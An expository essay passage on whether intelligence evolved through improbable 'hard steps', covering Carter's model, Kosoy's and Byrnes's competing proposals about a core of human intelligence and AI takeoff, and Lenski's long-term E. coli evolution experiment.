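Convergent evolution of intelligence cannot rule out luck before the lineages separated. Many lineages evolved very different eyes, for example, but all these eyes use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same controlling genes, which the common ancestor already had. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that some obscure feature of the wormlike ancestor may likewise have been essential to every clever animal since, and extraordinarily unlikely to arise. As far as they could tell, nervous systems evolved only once, so convergence cannot show that neurons were easy to evolve.

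It is also unclear how much we can infer about human intelligence from a crow's abilities. Chess programs beat every human player, but nobody can turn one into a general thinker through small improvements. Small changes to an octopus or crow brain may likewise never produce human-level intelligence. No other living lineage has reached that level, which might mean that the last steps are hard to evolve. But humans have taken over the role of dominant tool-user and driven many other species extinct. If the first species to reach this level usually prevents others from following, most civilizations will be the only one on their planet, even where human-level intelligence evolves easily.

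Shulman is left with three possible explanations for why clever animals evolved. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve from a simple nervous system. A very improbable step may separate clever animals from humans. *Computation complexity of AGI design* proposes such a step, a module that evolution found by luck. Or the improbable event may have been earlier, when the animals' common ancestor happened to evolve a brain plan that was unusually easy to extend. We cannot tell from convergence alone which explanation is right.

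### When improbable steps happen

The dates of evolutionary events provide a different kind of evidence. Carter noticed that the time intelligence took to evolve on Earth is within a factor of two of the Sun's total lifetime, which is around ten billion years. The Sun's lifetime depends on nuclear reactions, which have nothing to do with the pace of evolution, so one would expect intelligence typically to take either far less time or far more. If it typically took far less, it would probably have appeared much earlier on Earth. Carter concluded that it typically takes far more, so most suitable planets never produce it.

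The delay could come from a few hard steps, which are evolutionary transitions whose expected waiting time is much longer than the time a planet stays habitable. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter 2007) compares such a step to throwing two sixes in a row, which is likely in hundreds of throws but unlikely in a dozen.

Let *T* be the number of years the planet is habitable, and suppose a step has a small constant chance λ of happening each year, so that its expected waiting time is 1/λ. The probability density for the step to happen at time *t* is λe^(−λ*t*). If 1/λ is far longer than *T*, then λ*t* stays close to 0 and e^(−λ*t*) stays close to 1 for the whole period, so the density is always about λ. The step will probably not happen in that period, since its total chance is only about λ*T*. If it does, it is about equally likely to happen at any time in the period, so its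 average date is about *T*/2, whether the expected wait is a hundred times *T* or a trillion times *T*.

When *n* hard steps have to happen in order, the probability density for every correctly ordered set of dates is about the same, λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ. If all the steps happen in time, their dates are therefore distributed like the positions of *n* darts thrown at random at a line of length *T* and numbered from left to right. The darts divide the line into *n* + 1 gaps, including one before the first dart and one after the last.

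These gaps all have the same average length, which can be shown with a circle. If *n* + 1 points are placed at random on a circle of circumference *T*, the arcs between them have an average length of *T*/(*n* + 1) each, because nothing distinguishes one arc from another. Cutting the circle at one of the points and straightening it gives the line with its *n* darts. Hard steps are therefore about *T*/(*n* + 1) apart on average, with about the same time left after the last one. Given that all the steps are complete by *T*, the chance that they are complete by an earlier time *t* is (*t*/*T*)^*n*.

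These results do not depend on the values of λ, so the dates can help us estimate how many hard steps there were, but not how hard they were.

Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, apply the model to Earth, counting from 4.4 billion years ago, when there was already liquid water. The *n* gaps up to the last step and the one after it have the same average length, so dividing the time before the last step by the time remaining gives an estimate of *n*. Earlier studies estimated that plants would die out in about a billion years, as the Sun brightens and carbon dioxide runs low. This gives 4.4/1, or four to five hard steps. In Graham and colleagues' climate model, plants can last up to another 1.86 billion years before heat kills them, which gives 4.4/1.86, or about 2.4 steps.

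With four steps and a billion years left, *T* is 5.4 billion years and the average gap is 1.08 billion. The model puts the steps at about 3.3, 2.2, 1.2 and 0.1 billion years ago. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider four candidates: the origin of life (about 3.8 billion years ago in their main calculation), cells with nuclei (1.8 billion), sexual reproduction (1.2 billion) and human intelligence (roughly the present). These dates are close to the model's, but many other lists of milestones would also fit, because each date in the model typically varies by about a billion years in either direction.

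Carter's own count of hard steps changed with estimates of how long Earth would stay habitable. In 1983 he thought about five billion years remained, which was consistent with only one or two hard steps. By 2007 the estimate was about one billion, and Carter preferred five steps, or six if life began on Mars. His six were the origin of life, photosynthesizing bacteria, cells with nuclei, sexual reproduction, large animals and humans.

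The model is more useful for setting an upper limit on the number of hard steps. Shulman and Bostrom cite a calculation by the economist Robin Hanson for seven hard steps with 1.1 billion years of habitability remaining. Only 21% of planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as Earth did, which is roughly (4.5/5.6)^7. With dozens of hard steps, we should expect to be much closer to the end of Earth's habitable period. So luck may have carried evolution through a few hard steps, but it cannot have done so hundreds of times. Ordinary selection must have been enough for the rest. This is some evidence for long easy stretches between hard steps, though even a single hard step could be almost impossible.

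This spacing is also why Yudkowsky doubted that luck had distorted the hominid record. Shulman and Bostrom allow at most one hard step since the human and chimpanzee lines split. Even one would be surprising if only the apes of that time could have taken it, because with a billion years ahead of them, their chance of taking it within the first six million would be about 0.6%. It would be less surprising if many kinds of animals had been able to take it for hundreds of millions of years.

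Some kinds of luck would not show up in the dates of evolutionary milestones. For example, nervous systems might evolve quickly on most planets with life, but nearly all might have a layout that cannot develop into a human-level mind. If the first kind to appear filled every niche and kept better kinds from evolving, most planets would be stuck permanently, while the lucky few would progress without unusual delay. Shulman and Bostrom note that the hard-step model cannot detect such dead ends. They add that engineers could get stuck in the same way, though less easily.

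### How improbable the steps were

We cannot tell from dates how hard a hard step is, but we can still ask which levels of difficulty they exclude. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues did this with Bayesian statistics. For each transition, they considered expected waits from about five minutes (roughly the fastest that bacteria divide) to 10^19 years, and gave every power of ten in that range the same initial probability. They then revised these probabilities using the dates, and corrected for the fact that we could only have observed a success.

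The dates are strong evidence against short expected waits. A transition that took a billion years is unlikely to have an expected wait of a hundred million years. But expected waits longer than the lifetime of the Earth all fit the dates about equally well, so a quadrillion years fits as well as a trillion. With the four transitions listed above, the initial assumptions gave an 18% probability that intelligence had at least a 1% chance of evolving on Earth in time. The revision lowered this probability to 0.03%.

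That figure depends heavily on the longest expected wait considered. In a version with three transitions, capping the expected wait at about 40 billion years would raise to 10% the probability that intelligence had a better than one-in-ten chance, and capping it at about six billion years would raise that probability to 50%. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think such limits are unreasonably strict, and use protein folding to explain why. A chain of 300 amino acids can take more than 10^285 shapes, so a random search for the right one would never finish. Most real proteins fold within seconds because evolution has selected chains whose energy falls steadily as they approach the right shape. Before life began, there was no selection to make a search easier in this way.

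Protein folding shows that a search takes far longer without a slope to follow than with one. Nobody knows which kind of search led to the first cell. So the calculation gives good reason to doubt that intelligence evolves quickly and reliably under constant conditions, but little reason to believe any particular figure for how rare it is. We would learn much more from finding a second, independent origin of one of these transitions. Multicellular life, for instance, is thought to have evolved more than 40 times, so that transition cannot be extremely difficult.

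### Waiting for the planet

A step can also come late because the planet's environment did not allow it earlier. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) propose that there may have been no hard steps. They examine five popular candidates: the origin of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, cells with nuclei, animals and humans. They accept that these fit the hard-step pattern fairly well, since the gaps between them average 0.84 billion years and the longest is only two or three times the shortest. But slow environmental changes could have produced the same pattern.

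Their main example is oxygen. Earth's air contained almost none until about 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and it reached roughly today's level only 420 to 400 million years ago. People cannot live permanently with less than about 53% to 59% of today's oxygen, and an open fire needs about 88%. Earth has therefore been suitable for humans for only the last 9% of its history. On this account, humans evolved late because Earth could not have supported them earlier, and their evolution may have been fairly likely once it could.

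Mills and colleagues also question whether the five steps happened only once. Other lineages may have taken the same step but died out without leaving recognizable fossils, or the first to take it may have prevented others from doing so. For example, biologists long believed that the ancestors of plants and algae were the only complex cells to have turned a captured bacterium into a permanent organ of photosynthesis, more than a billion years ago. They later realized that an amoeba, *Paulinella*, had done much the same within the last 140 million years. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have learned that the step happened twice.

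Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-step model. The rise of oxygen could have been a lucky event, which would make the improbable step geological rather than biological. They think oxygen was probably bound to rise eventually once photosynthesis had begun, but this is uncertain.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a similar idea. They assumed that land vertebrates could not evolve until oxygen was high enough, about 800 million years ago, and that intelligence could not evolve until there were land vertebrates, about 340 million years ago. This made quick transitions look much more likely, but more than 60% of the probability remained on cases where intelligence had less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of evolving. Much of that 60% reflects the initial assumptions, since the dates cannot rule out very long waits. Their stronger reply is that a rival theory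 has to explain why several transitions took so long, not only the last one. In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, a response to Mills and colleagues, Hanson considers roughly three to nine hard steps a reasonable explanation of the history so far, or fewer if environmental delays took up part of the time.

For AI, the reason brains took so long to evolve matters more than how long they took. If they took billions of years because the air lacked oxygen, we can infer very little from the delay about how hard it is to find a design for a mind, since computers don't need oxygen.

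### The price of repeating the search

Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computation it would take to replay the evolution of brains. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each has about 10^5 neurons, as a fruit fly does, insects have 10^24 neurons in total, and other animals might raise that to 10^25. Simulating one neuron for one second takes from about one operation in the simplest models to 10^10 in the most detailed. To simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, the computer would also have to run a billion times faster than real time.

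They put the total at between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, although multiplying these inputs gives about 10^34 at the lower end. The fastest supercomputer at the time performed 10^16. Computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years, so another century at that pace would barely have reached the bottom of the range.

A deliberate search for intelligence could require far less computation than a full simulation of evolution. Much of natural selection acts on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as immune defenses against evolving parasites, and evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been fatal. Engineers could select for intelligence directly, and could test their creatures on abstract problems instead of simulating their bodies and surroundings. Shulman and Bostrom say that this might reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and see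 no good way to narrow the range. They doubt that the reduction would be large enough to make a replay of evolution practical.

Replaying evolution would take even more computation if Earth was lucky. If only one planet in a million gets from the first neurons to human intelligence, a replay has to simulate about a million planets to be reasonably sure of a success. The estimate of 10^31 to 10^44 covers only the search that happened to work here, so it is not a safe upper limit on the computation needed to evolve intelligence unless we already know that Earth was not unusually lucky.

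Much of the luck evolution may have needed would be irrelevant to AI developers, however. They do not need to create life, cells with nuclei or sexual reproduction, because they already have computers. The stage that matters most to them starts with nervous systems, where convergence gives the clearest evidence. Evolution got from a worm's simple nerves to the abilities of crows, elephants and octopuses along separate lines, so this probably took no extraordinary luck once the worm existed. An engineer who had the equivalent of the worm's nervous system would have good reason to expect steady progress over the same range.

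Observation selection effects could still hide how unlikely evolution was to produce even a nervous system like the worm's. Simple computer models of neurons predict the behavior of real neurons quite well, which suggests that engineers can copy what matters, but the models may leave out something subtle and important. If the only real obstacle was a lucky early brain plan, most of the difficulty would lie far below the level of a mouse. Shulman concludes that, in that case, we might have little warning between AI at the level of a mouse or a chimpanzee and AI at the level of a human.

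## Two opposite proposals about the core of human intelligence

Evidence from clever animals and from the dates of evolutionary steps does not settle whether human intelligence depends on one special ingredient. Two AI researchers have argued that it does, but they disagree about how hard the ingredient is to find. Vanessa Kosoy proposed in 2015 that nobody can design it, so AI developers will have to copy it from the brain. Steven Byrnes proposed in 2025 that it is a fairly simple learning algorithm, and that superintelligence will follow within about two years once a working version exists.

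### Kosoy's hard module

Kosoy's proposal appears in *Computation complexity of AGI design*, a February 2015 forum post signed "Squark". Squark later claimed authorship of *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017), which lists Kosoy's e-mail address. Kosoy is now research lead at CORAL, an AI alignment group.

The post treats designing an AGI as an optimization problem, where the goal is to find, among all possible programs, one that scores high on a metric of intelligence. The AI theorists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed one such metric, which averages a program's success over a vast range of environments and gives simpler environments more weight. Kosoy conjectures that the work required to find a high-scoring program grows exponentially with the program's length. A 1,000-bit program is only as long as 125 characters of text, but there are about 10^301 programs of that length.

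The conjecture rests on analogies. NP-complete problems are the NP-hard ones whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most theorists doubt that there is a quick method for solving them all, because it would be implausibly powerful. An AGI would be similarly powerful, since people could give it almost any problem.

Another analogy comes from Solomonoff induction, an idealized way of predicting data. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight. No computer can do this in full, but a computer can do it if each program is limited to *T* steps. A program can read at most about *T* bits of its own code in *T* steps, so there are up to 2^*T* programs to try, and running them all takes about *T* × 2^*T* steps. For *T* = 100, that is about 10^32 steps. A machine that could solve NP-complete problems instantly would make the calculation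 manageable, under some assumptions about accuracy.

Kosoy also mentions logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about questions that logic already settles, such as whether an unproved conjecture follows from the axioms. If NP-complete problems were easy, a computer could quickly find any reasonably short proof, which would remove much of this uncertainty.

To measure how hard a mind is to find, Kosoy uses Levin complexity. For any string of symbols *x*, such as the code of an AGI, the definition is

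Levin complexity of *x* = the smallest possible value of *L*(*p*) + log₂ *T*(*p*)

where *p* is a program that outputs *x*, *L*(*p*) is its length in bits and *T*(*p*) is the number of steps it takes. The logarithm makes sense if we imagine a blind search for *p*. Someone who tries all programs of length *L* for *T* steps each needs 2^*L* × *T* steps, which equals 2^(*L* + log₂ *T*). Levin complexity is therefore roughly the logarithm of the cost of a blind search. A million zeros have low complexity, because a program of perhaps 100 bits can print them in about a million steps, which add only 20 bits. A record of a million coin tosses has a complexity of about a million, because almost certainly no much shorter program reproduces it. Kosoy guesses that more intelligent programs have higher Levin complexity, and that human intelligence is too complex for any feasible search to find.

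Evolution should then have failed too. Kosoy answers that it nearly always does, but that in an infinite universe it succeeds somewhere, and only those places have observers. The two modules are meant to explain why such an improbable event came just before the hominids' quick progress. In this account, an early version of the easy module first worked with a crude rule of thumb, which substituted for the hard module in a narrow range of situations. The real hard module then appeared by chance in an ancestor much like a chimpanzee and replaced the rule of thumb. After that, selection only had to adapt the easy module to the hard one, which it could do in small steps.

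A hard step should usually come long after the traits it depends on, because the wait for it is long. Kosoy's best candidate for such a trait is hands, which Kosoy dates to 100 million years ago. Kosoy also estimates that Earth will have trees for another 600 million years. If the hard step could have come at any time in those 700 million years, it had about a one-in-seven chance of coming in the first 100 million, so its coming that early is no great coincidence.

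If Kosoy is right, AI developers have to reverse-engineer the brain. They could modify its easy module, or extract the hard module and write a new easy one around it, but they could not design a better hard module. How far intelligence could then rise would depend on how much the easy module can still be improved, and Kosoy thought the answer was probably a lot. The most likely route was a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo.

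### Objections to the hard module

One reader pointed out that the number of steps a computation needs can grow exponentially and still be manageable at the size that matters. For instance, 2^40 steps is about a trillion, which a laptop can perform in minutes. Kosoy agreed, and called the post's argument handwaving. Another reader noted that nobody needs the most intelligent program of a given length, only one about as good as a person, and that many NP-hard problems have good approximate solutions. Kosoy replied that a proof of hardness would still be some evidence against designing an AGI. But *Computation complexity of AGI design* doesn't estimate how complex a human-level program has to be, and without that estimate we can't use the conjecture to judge whether human-level AI is feasible.

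Levin complexity also fits the problem badly. A commenter objected that, because of the logarithm, long computations add little to the complexity, with even 2^100 years of computing adding only about 160 bits. He also noticed a loophole, in which a short program outputs a second short program that searches for an AGI when run, so the second program would count as an AGI of low complexity. Kosoy closed the loophole by pointing out that the metric penalizes slow programs, so one that searched for a long time would score badly.

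The same commenter's remark about random sequences is harder to answer. Random sequences have the highest possible complexity, yet anyone can produce one by tossing a coin. Levin complexity measures how hard it is to find one particular string, but someone who wants a random sequence will accept any of them. Likewise, AI developers can use any program that performs as well as the one in a human brain. If such programs are common, or if a partly working program shows which changes would improve it, the search can be easy even though every solution is very complex.

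Other readers mentioned octopuses, dolphins and birds. If these animals became clever without the hard module, the module can explain only the difference between them and us. Kosoy was more confident that a hard step had occurred than that it came after the split from chimpanzees. An earlier step would fit the octopuses better, but it would no longer explain why hominids changed so fast.

In a longer exchange, the commenter noted that computers in 2015 could beat people at chess and plan the logistics of large companies, which no chimpanzee can do, but could not cope with a jungle or control limbs as well as a chimpanzee. The commenter inferred that getting from a worm to a chimpanzee was harder than getting from a chimpanzee to a human. Kosoy answered that these programs were narrow and failed at creative tasks such as proving theorems or formulating theories of physics.

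The commenter suggested that mathematicians draw their creativity from many ordinary skills. Mathematicians often say that they "see" a structure, so they may be using the spatial sense that helped their ancestors leap between branches. Theorem-proving programs may have lacked such aids. Kosoy replied with the most testable claim in the discussion, that nobody could in practice invent these aids without copying them from an actual brain.

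### Byrnes's simple core

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) develops his comparison of the genome to the code of a learning algorithm. He argues that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that today's language models lack. His main evidence is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which he regards as a single learning algorithm that starts out random and repeats much the same structure about 100 million times. Even if that is wrong, the design of the whole brain has to fit in the genome, which holds at most about 750 megabytes. People with brains built from that one design invented farming, science and rockets, which have no obvious connection with life on the savannah.

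"Simple" and "complex" conflict less here than they seem to. An algorithm of 10,000 bits would fit on one page, which is simple by Byrnes's standards, yet a blind search would have to choose among 2^10,000 candidates. Researchers can do better than blind search by working out what a learning algorithm has to do, testing its parts separately and studying brains. Kosoy and Byrnes disagree about whether that is enough.

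One objection is that the companies that spend billions on AI would probably have found such an algorithm already. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much money at stake, but he lists a few inventions that could have come years earlier, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. Many proofs that look elegant in hindsight took enormous effort to find. These examples show that a simple idea can go undiscovered for a long time, which makes his view possible but not especially likely.

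His takeoff forecast starts when the new kind of AI first does something impressive that clearly points towards AGI. He guesses that getting from there to superintelligence will take 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most about two years of calendar time. A single training run might even be enough. By comparison, he says that *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models develop into superintelligence, puts the same research at millions of person-years. He also thinks one gaming graphics card could be enough to train a human-level system, so tens of thousands of groups could do it.

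In Bostrom's relation, this means recalcitrance stays low from the first impressive results to superintelligence. Takeoff would be very fast even if nobody increased the research effort and AI did none of the research. Self-improving AI would only shorten an already short takeoff.

Byrnes expects most of the work to come before the new AI looks useful. Language models become useful early because they imitate human writing. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, so he thinks any flaw that kept it from superintelligence would also keep it from using language or doing serious intellectual work. His analogy is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. It takes a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled human, but very little more to get it far beyond that. A brain-like system could also gain from more neurons, higher speed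 and the ability to copy itself.

Christiano's view of takeoff suggests the reply that developers could use size, speed and copying before AI reached human level, to make up for whatever it still did badly, and that this would make progress smoother. Byrnes answers that a smooth takeoff needs an obstacle that lets a system do impressive things but keeps it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he cannot think of one.

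Slow feedback might be such an obstacle. AlphaZero could play a game quickly, and the winner was always clear. An AI that develops drugs or runs companies has to wait for results, and it may be unclear which of its decisions caused them. Byrnes's system could be very good at learning and still need years of experience in such fields. No animal has a much larger version of the human cortex, so we also can't observe what happens when the same algorithm gets far more neurons. Byrnes admits that his figures are guesses.

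### Both proposals in late 2026

AI has done well at the kind of task that Kosoy considered out of reach. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to have their AI models solve ten research-level questions. By November AI had helped to solve several famous open problems. Nobody reverse-engineered a brain to make this possible, so Kosoy's practical forecast was wrong about mathematics. The claim that nobody could reproduce a mathematician's creative skills without copying them from a brain was also wrong, unless learning from human writing counts as copying.

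A defender of the hard module can say that human writing is a product of the module, and that a system that learns to continue this writing picks up some of what the module does. Developers also hire doctors and people with PhDs to write out examples of their reasoning. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) describes this practice and infers from it that AI still lacked an essential core of learning. The essay predates most of the year's mathematical results, but the practice shows how much human expertise goes into these systems.

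Levin complexity makes this defense more precise. Training code is fairly short, and even 10^27 steps of training would add only about 90 bits to the total. So if a trained system contains complicated knowledge that no feasible search could find from scratch, nearly all of that knowledge must have come from the training data. Byrnes gives an example that supports the defense, though he uses it to make a different point. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language around them created one, whereas a language model trained on no grammatical text would not start producing grammar. Nobody has yet shown that AI can reach its present general ability without learning from people.

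Under this defense, a mind can still be very hard to find from nothing, but most of what Kosoy inferred from that about AI no longer follows. If developers can acquire the hard module's abilities from text, the module is no barrier to entry. It may not set a low ceiling on AI's abilities either, because the new proofs were not in anyone's writing. AI may have found them by applying human ways of reasoning to new problems, as mathematicians do, but it has already gone beyond what mathematicians had managed.

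The same results count against Byrnes's low opinion of language models. He attributed their power almost entirely to imitation. He expected them to hit a natural ceiling at existing human knowledge and saw no clear way to improve them much beyond it. He also expected them to remain research aids, like search engines or programming tools, and never to become autonomous researchers. But according to Anthropic's figures for August 2026, AI was already doing a substantial share of the company's research with little supervision.

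Byrnes sets a harder test for AGI than a proof or a research task. The AI must found a company and bring it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue with no human help. The 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* includes AI's continuing struggle to run a business in its main evidence. The success of one method also doesn't rule out a better one, so intelligence may still have a simple core. Byrnes still held this view in July 2026, when he added a note to his post arguing that it is somewhat misleading to say language models have improved through a long series of better algorithms. To the extent that they have, he thinks the reasons lie in the models' dependence on data and computing power, and would not apply to brain-like AI.

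It has become less certain that people will find the simple core before AI does. Byrnes considered the possibility that AI would find it first and said he was not sure he cared, since he was mainly concerned with what would happen after the discovery. But it matters for takeoff speed, because AI systems that did the work of 1,000 researchers could complete 30 person-years of research in eleven days if the work divided perfectly. Research rarely divides so well, but even a much less efficient workforce could cross Byrnes's gap in far less than two years.

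Kosoy has moved closer to Byrnes. Shortly after the 2015 post appeared, Kosoy added that its treatment of observation selection effects was "unforgivably oversimplified", but stood by the conclusion. In December 2023, *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* (Kosoy, 2023) emphasized several key properties of human thinking that AI algorithms lacked. Kosoy expected qualitative advances in algorithms to supply them, probably in spurts, and considered a fairly fast takeoff plausible, though later than Christiano or Yudkowsky expected. Kosoy also argued that imitation is a wasteful way to learn a task. A model that imitates people has to reproduce their spelling and style as well as their correct answers, so a well-designed agent could learn the same task with far fewer resources.

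In the same review, Kosoy describes how a better algorithm could suddenly speed up progress. Suppose AI ability *x* grows at a rate of *kx*², where *k* depends on the kind of AI. Ability then grows smoothly but becomes infinite after a time of 1/(*kx*), so in practice something has to stop the growth before then. Now suppose that a new kind of AI, designed to improve itself, starts out behind the old kind but has a *k* ten times as large. When it catches up, ability does not jump, but it starts to grow ten times as fast. If an observer extrapolating from the old kind of AI expected the explosion in ten years at that moment, the new kind would reach it in one.

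## Bacteria in the laboratory: steady gains and one rare innovation

Researchers can't rerun human evolution, but bacteria reproduce quickly enough for them to watch tens of thousands of generations and repeat parts of that history. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from almost identical cells, and they are still evolving. Every population that researchers have been able to keep measuring has kept improving, but more and more slowly. One population also acquired an ability that the other eleven lack.

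### Twelve flasks and a freezer

Each population lives in a flask with 10 ml of liquid and a little glucose, the only food in it that the original bacteria could use. Every day a researcher moves 0.1 ml into 9.9 ml of fresh liquid. The transferred 1% of bacteria multiply about a hundredfold before the glucose runs out, which takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6, generations. Bacteria that start growing sooner or divide faster leave more descendants. *Return of the coli* (The Long-Term Evolution Experiment, November 2025) reports that the team had just frozen samples from generation 82,500. At the usual pace, the populations would reach about 85,000 generations by December 2026.

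The team freezes samples every 500 generations, and the frozen cells survive, so researchers can thaw an ancestor and make it compete with its distant descendants in the same flask. The competitors differ in a harmless genetic marker that makes their colonies red or white, which lets researchers count each kind before and after. Relative fitness, *w*, is the descendants' growth rate divided by the ancestor's. If the two start in equal numbers and *w* is 1.7, then by the time the total has grown a hundredfold, the ancestors have multiplied about 21-fold and the descendants about 179-fold.

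### A curve without a ceiling

In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski used such competitions to trace fitness over the first 50,000 generations. They fitted two curves to the data, which Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, give as follows, with *t* as the number of generations:

hyperbola: *w* = 1 + 0.7007*t* / (*t* + 4431)

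power law: *w* = (0.00515*t* + 1)^0.0950

Fitness levels off at 1.7007 on the hyperbola but has no upper limit on the power law. The power law gives a fitness of 52.5^0.0950, or about 1.46, at 10,000 generations and 258.5^0.0950, or about 1.70, at 50,000. So the first 10,000 generations raised fitness by 46%, and the next 40,000 raised it by another 16%. The hyperbola gives 1.49 and 1.64 at the same points. Both curves fit well, but the power law fits much better. When Wiser and his co-authors fitted both curves to only the earlier data, the power law predicted later fitness accurately, whereas the hyperbola consistently predicted too little improvement.

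Lenski and colleagues then tested the two curves on new data. They ran more than 1,100 competitions with bacteria from nine of the populations at 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000 generations. The hyperbola predicted that fitness would rise 1.3% over those 20,000 generations, and the power law predicted 3.9%. The measured gain was 5.1%, and average fitness rose in all nine populations in both halves of the period.

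Fitness can increase without limit and still rise very slowly. If the power law continued to hold, the bacteria would be twice as fit as their ancestor after about 286,000 generations, or 120 years of daily transfers, and four times as fit after some 420 million generations, or 175,000 years. Each doubling of the number of generations raises fitness by about 7%. Whether that gain is small depends on what we measure, because a strain that grows 7% faster than its rival would outnumber it by thousands to one after a month in the same flask.

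Lenski's essay *What is adaptation by natural selection?* describes two causes that together produce a power law in a simple model. First, a beneficial mutation tends to help less in a bacterium that is already fit. Second, these bacteria reproduce asexually, so two lineages with different beneficial mutations cannot combine them and instead compete until one displaces the other.

Faster mutation helped surprisingly little. Three of the nine populations had evolved mutation rates about 100 times those of the other six. These three were the fittest at every date, but any two populations typically differed in fitness by only about 5%. A higher mutation rate is only roughly comparable to giving a research team a hundred times as many good researchers, because far more mutations are harmful than helpful.

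Another population, Ara+1, was the least fit of the nine and also gained the least between 40,000 and 60,000 generations, even though one would expect the least fit population to have the most room for improvement. Lenski and colleagues infer that it has moved into a part of the design space with fewer or smaller improvements nearby. All the populations started out nearly identical and had the same food, so chance events early in a search can affect how easy later progress is.

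### Learning to eat citrate

The liquid in the flasks has always contained a second possible food, citrate, which Lenski included for its chemical properties. By weight, there is about thirteen times as much citrate as glucose. *E. coli* has a gene, *citT*, for a transporter that brings citrate into the cell, but the gene is normally active only without oxygen, and the flasks contain plenty. For more than 30,000 generations, no population used citrate, although billions of mutations occurred in each, according to the summary of a 2008 paper by Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski reproduced in Discover's *Historical contingency & evolution in E. coli*.

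Then, at around 31,000 generations, one population began to use citrate weakly. By 33,000 generations, some of its bacteria used citrate well, and the population had grown several-fold. *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (Blount, Barrick and colleagues, 2012) traced the change to a copying error that duplicated a stretch of DNA and placed a copy of *citT* next to a promoter (a genetic switch) that works when oxygen is present.

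The mutation might have taken so long to appear because it was extraordinarily rare, or because it depended on earlier mutations. Blount, Borland and Lenski tested this by thawing bacteria from different points in the population's history and letting them evolve again. If the mutation was merely rare, bacteria from every date should have been equally likely to produce it. Later bacteria were more likely to do so, which showed that earlier mutations had made it more likely.

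According to *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*, the population had adapted early on to eating acetate, which other cells release. This seems to have prepared it for citrate use by changing its metabolism so that taking in citrate, previously harmful, became slightly beneficial. Timing also mattered, because in the early generations a bacterium that used citrate weakly would have had to compete with others that were gaining large advantages in growing on glucose. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, conclude that the population had to keep its potential for citrate use until this competition subsided.

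### Getting the same trait in weeks

In *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection* (2016), Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich argued that the trait had been rare only because of how Lenski's team ran the experiment. Van Hofwegen's team gave the bacteria nothing but citrate in some flasks. In others they added enough glucose or glycerol for about six generations and transferred the bacteria once a week instead of once a day. After the glucose or glycerol ran out, any cell that could use citrate had most of the week to multiply while the others starved.

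They obtained 46 independent citrate users, some after as few as 12 generations. Fifteen of 16 flasks of K-12, a common laboratory strain, produced the trait within nine weeks at the same citrate concentration as in Lenski's flasks. Six of 12 flasks of Lenski's own ancestral strain did. The mutations were the same kind Lenski's group had found, extra copies of *citT* and a new switch. Bacteria without a *citT* gene never acquired the trait.

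Daily transfers make the trait hard to evolve. Extra copies of *citT* slow a cell's growth on glucose and help it only briefly, between the glucose running out and the next transfer. New citrate users also take days to start growing, and by then a researcher has poured most of them away. The transporter expels a useful substance, succinate, for each citrate it takes in. K-12 can recover the succinate, but Lenski's strain needs another mutation to do so, a further handicap that *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, a 2025 letter, also emphasizes. The six flasks with his strain accordingly produced only weak citrate users, and only one of the six contained glucose, as his do, rather than glycerol.

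Blount and Lenski published a reply, which the blog post *An Intelligent Design Creationist disputes the evolution of citrate utilization* (2016) quotes at length. The title refers to Scott Minnich, a fellow of the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design. Blount and Lenski accepted the experiments and data but rejected the interpretation. Their own 2008 paper had already reported that some of the prepared bacteria produced citrate users within weeks on plates where citrate was the food. They argued that getting the trait quickly under other conditions does not make it less rare under theirs. They also rejected the claim that the bacteria had gained no new genetic information because they had only rearranged existing genes. They wrote that, by that standard, a new book contains no new information because it uses old letters.

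Both groups seem to be right about how rare the trait is, because they measured it under different conditions. It took more than 30,000 generations to appear in one of twelve populations when selection rewarded fast growth on glucose, but only weeks to appear in at least half the flasks when selection rewarded growth on citrate. Van Hofwegen and colleagues showed that the long preparation is unnecessary if selection favors the trait directly. This supports the idea that human ancestors changed quickly because selection began to favor different abilities. It also means that a trait that evolves once and late can be mistaken for a hard step, even if a different feeding schedule would have made it common.

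### Peaks and detours

The acetate story is an example of epistasis, in which the effect of one mutation depends on which others are present. Epistasis determines the shape of a fitness landscape. In the simplest model, each of *n* genes has two variants, so there are 2^*n* possible genomes, and two genomes are neighbours if they differ in one gene. A population moves from a genome to a fitter neighbour until it reaches a local peak, where no neighbour is fitter, though a fitter genome may exist elsewhere. If every mutation is either always helpful or always harmful, there is only one peak, and the population reaches it in at most *n* steps.

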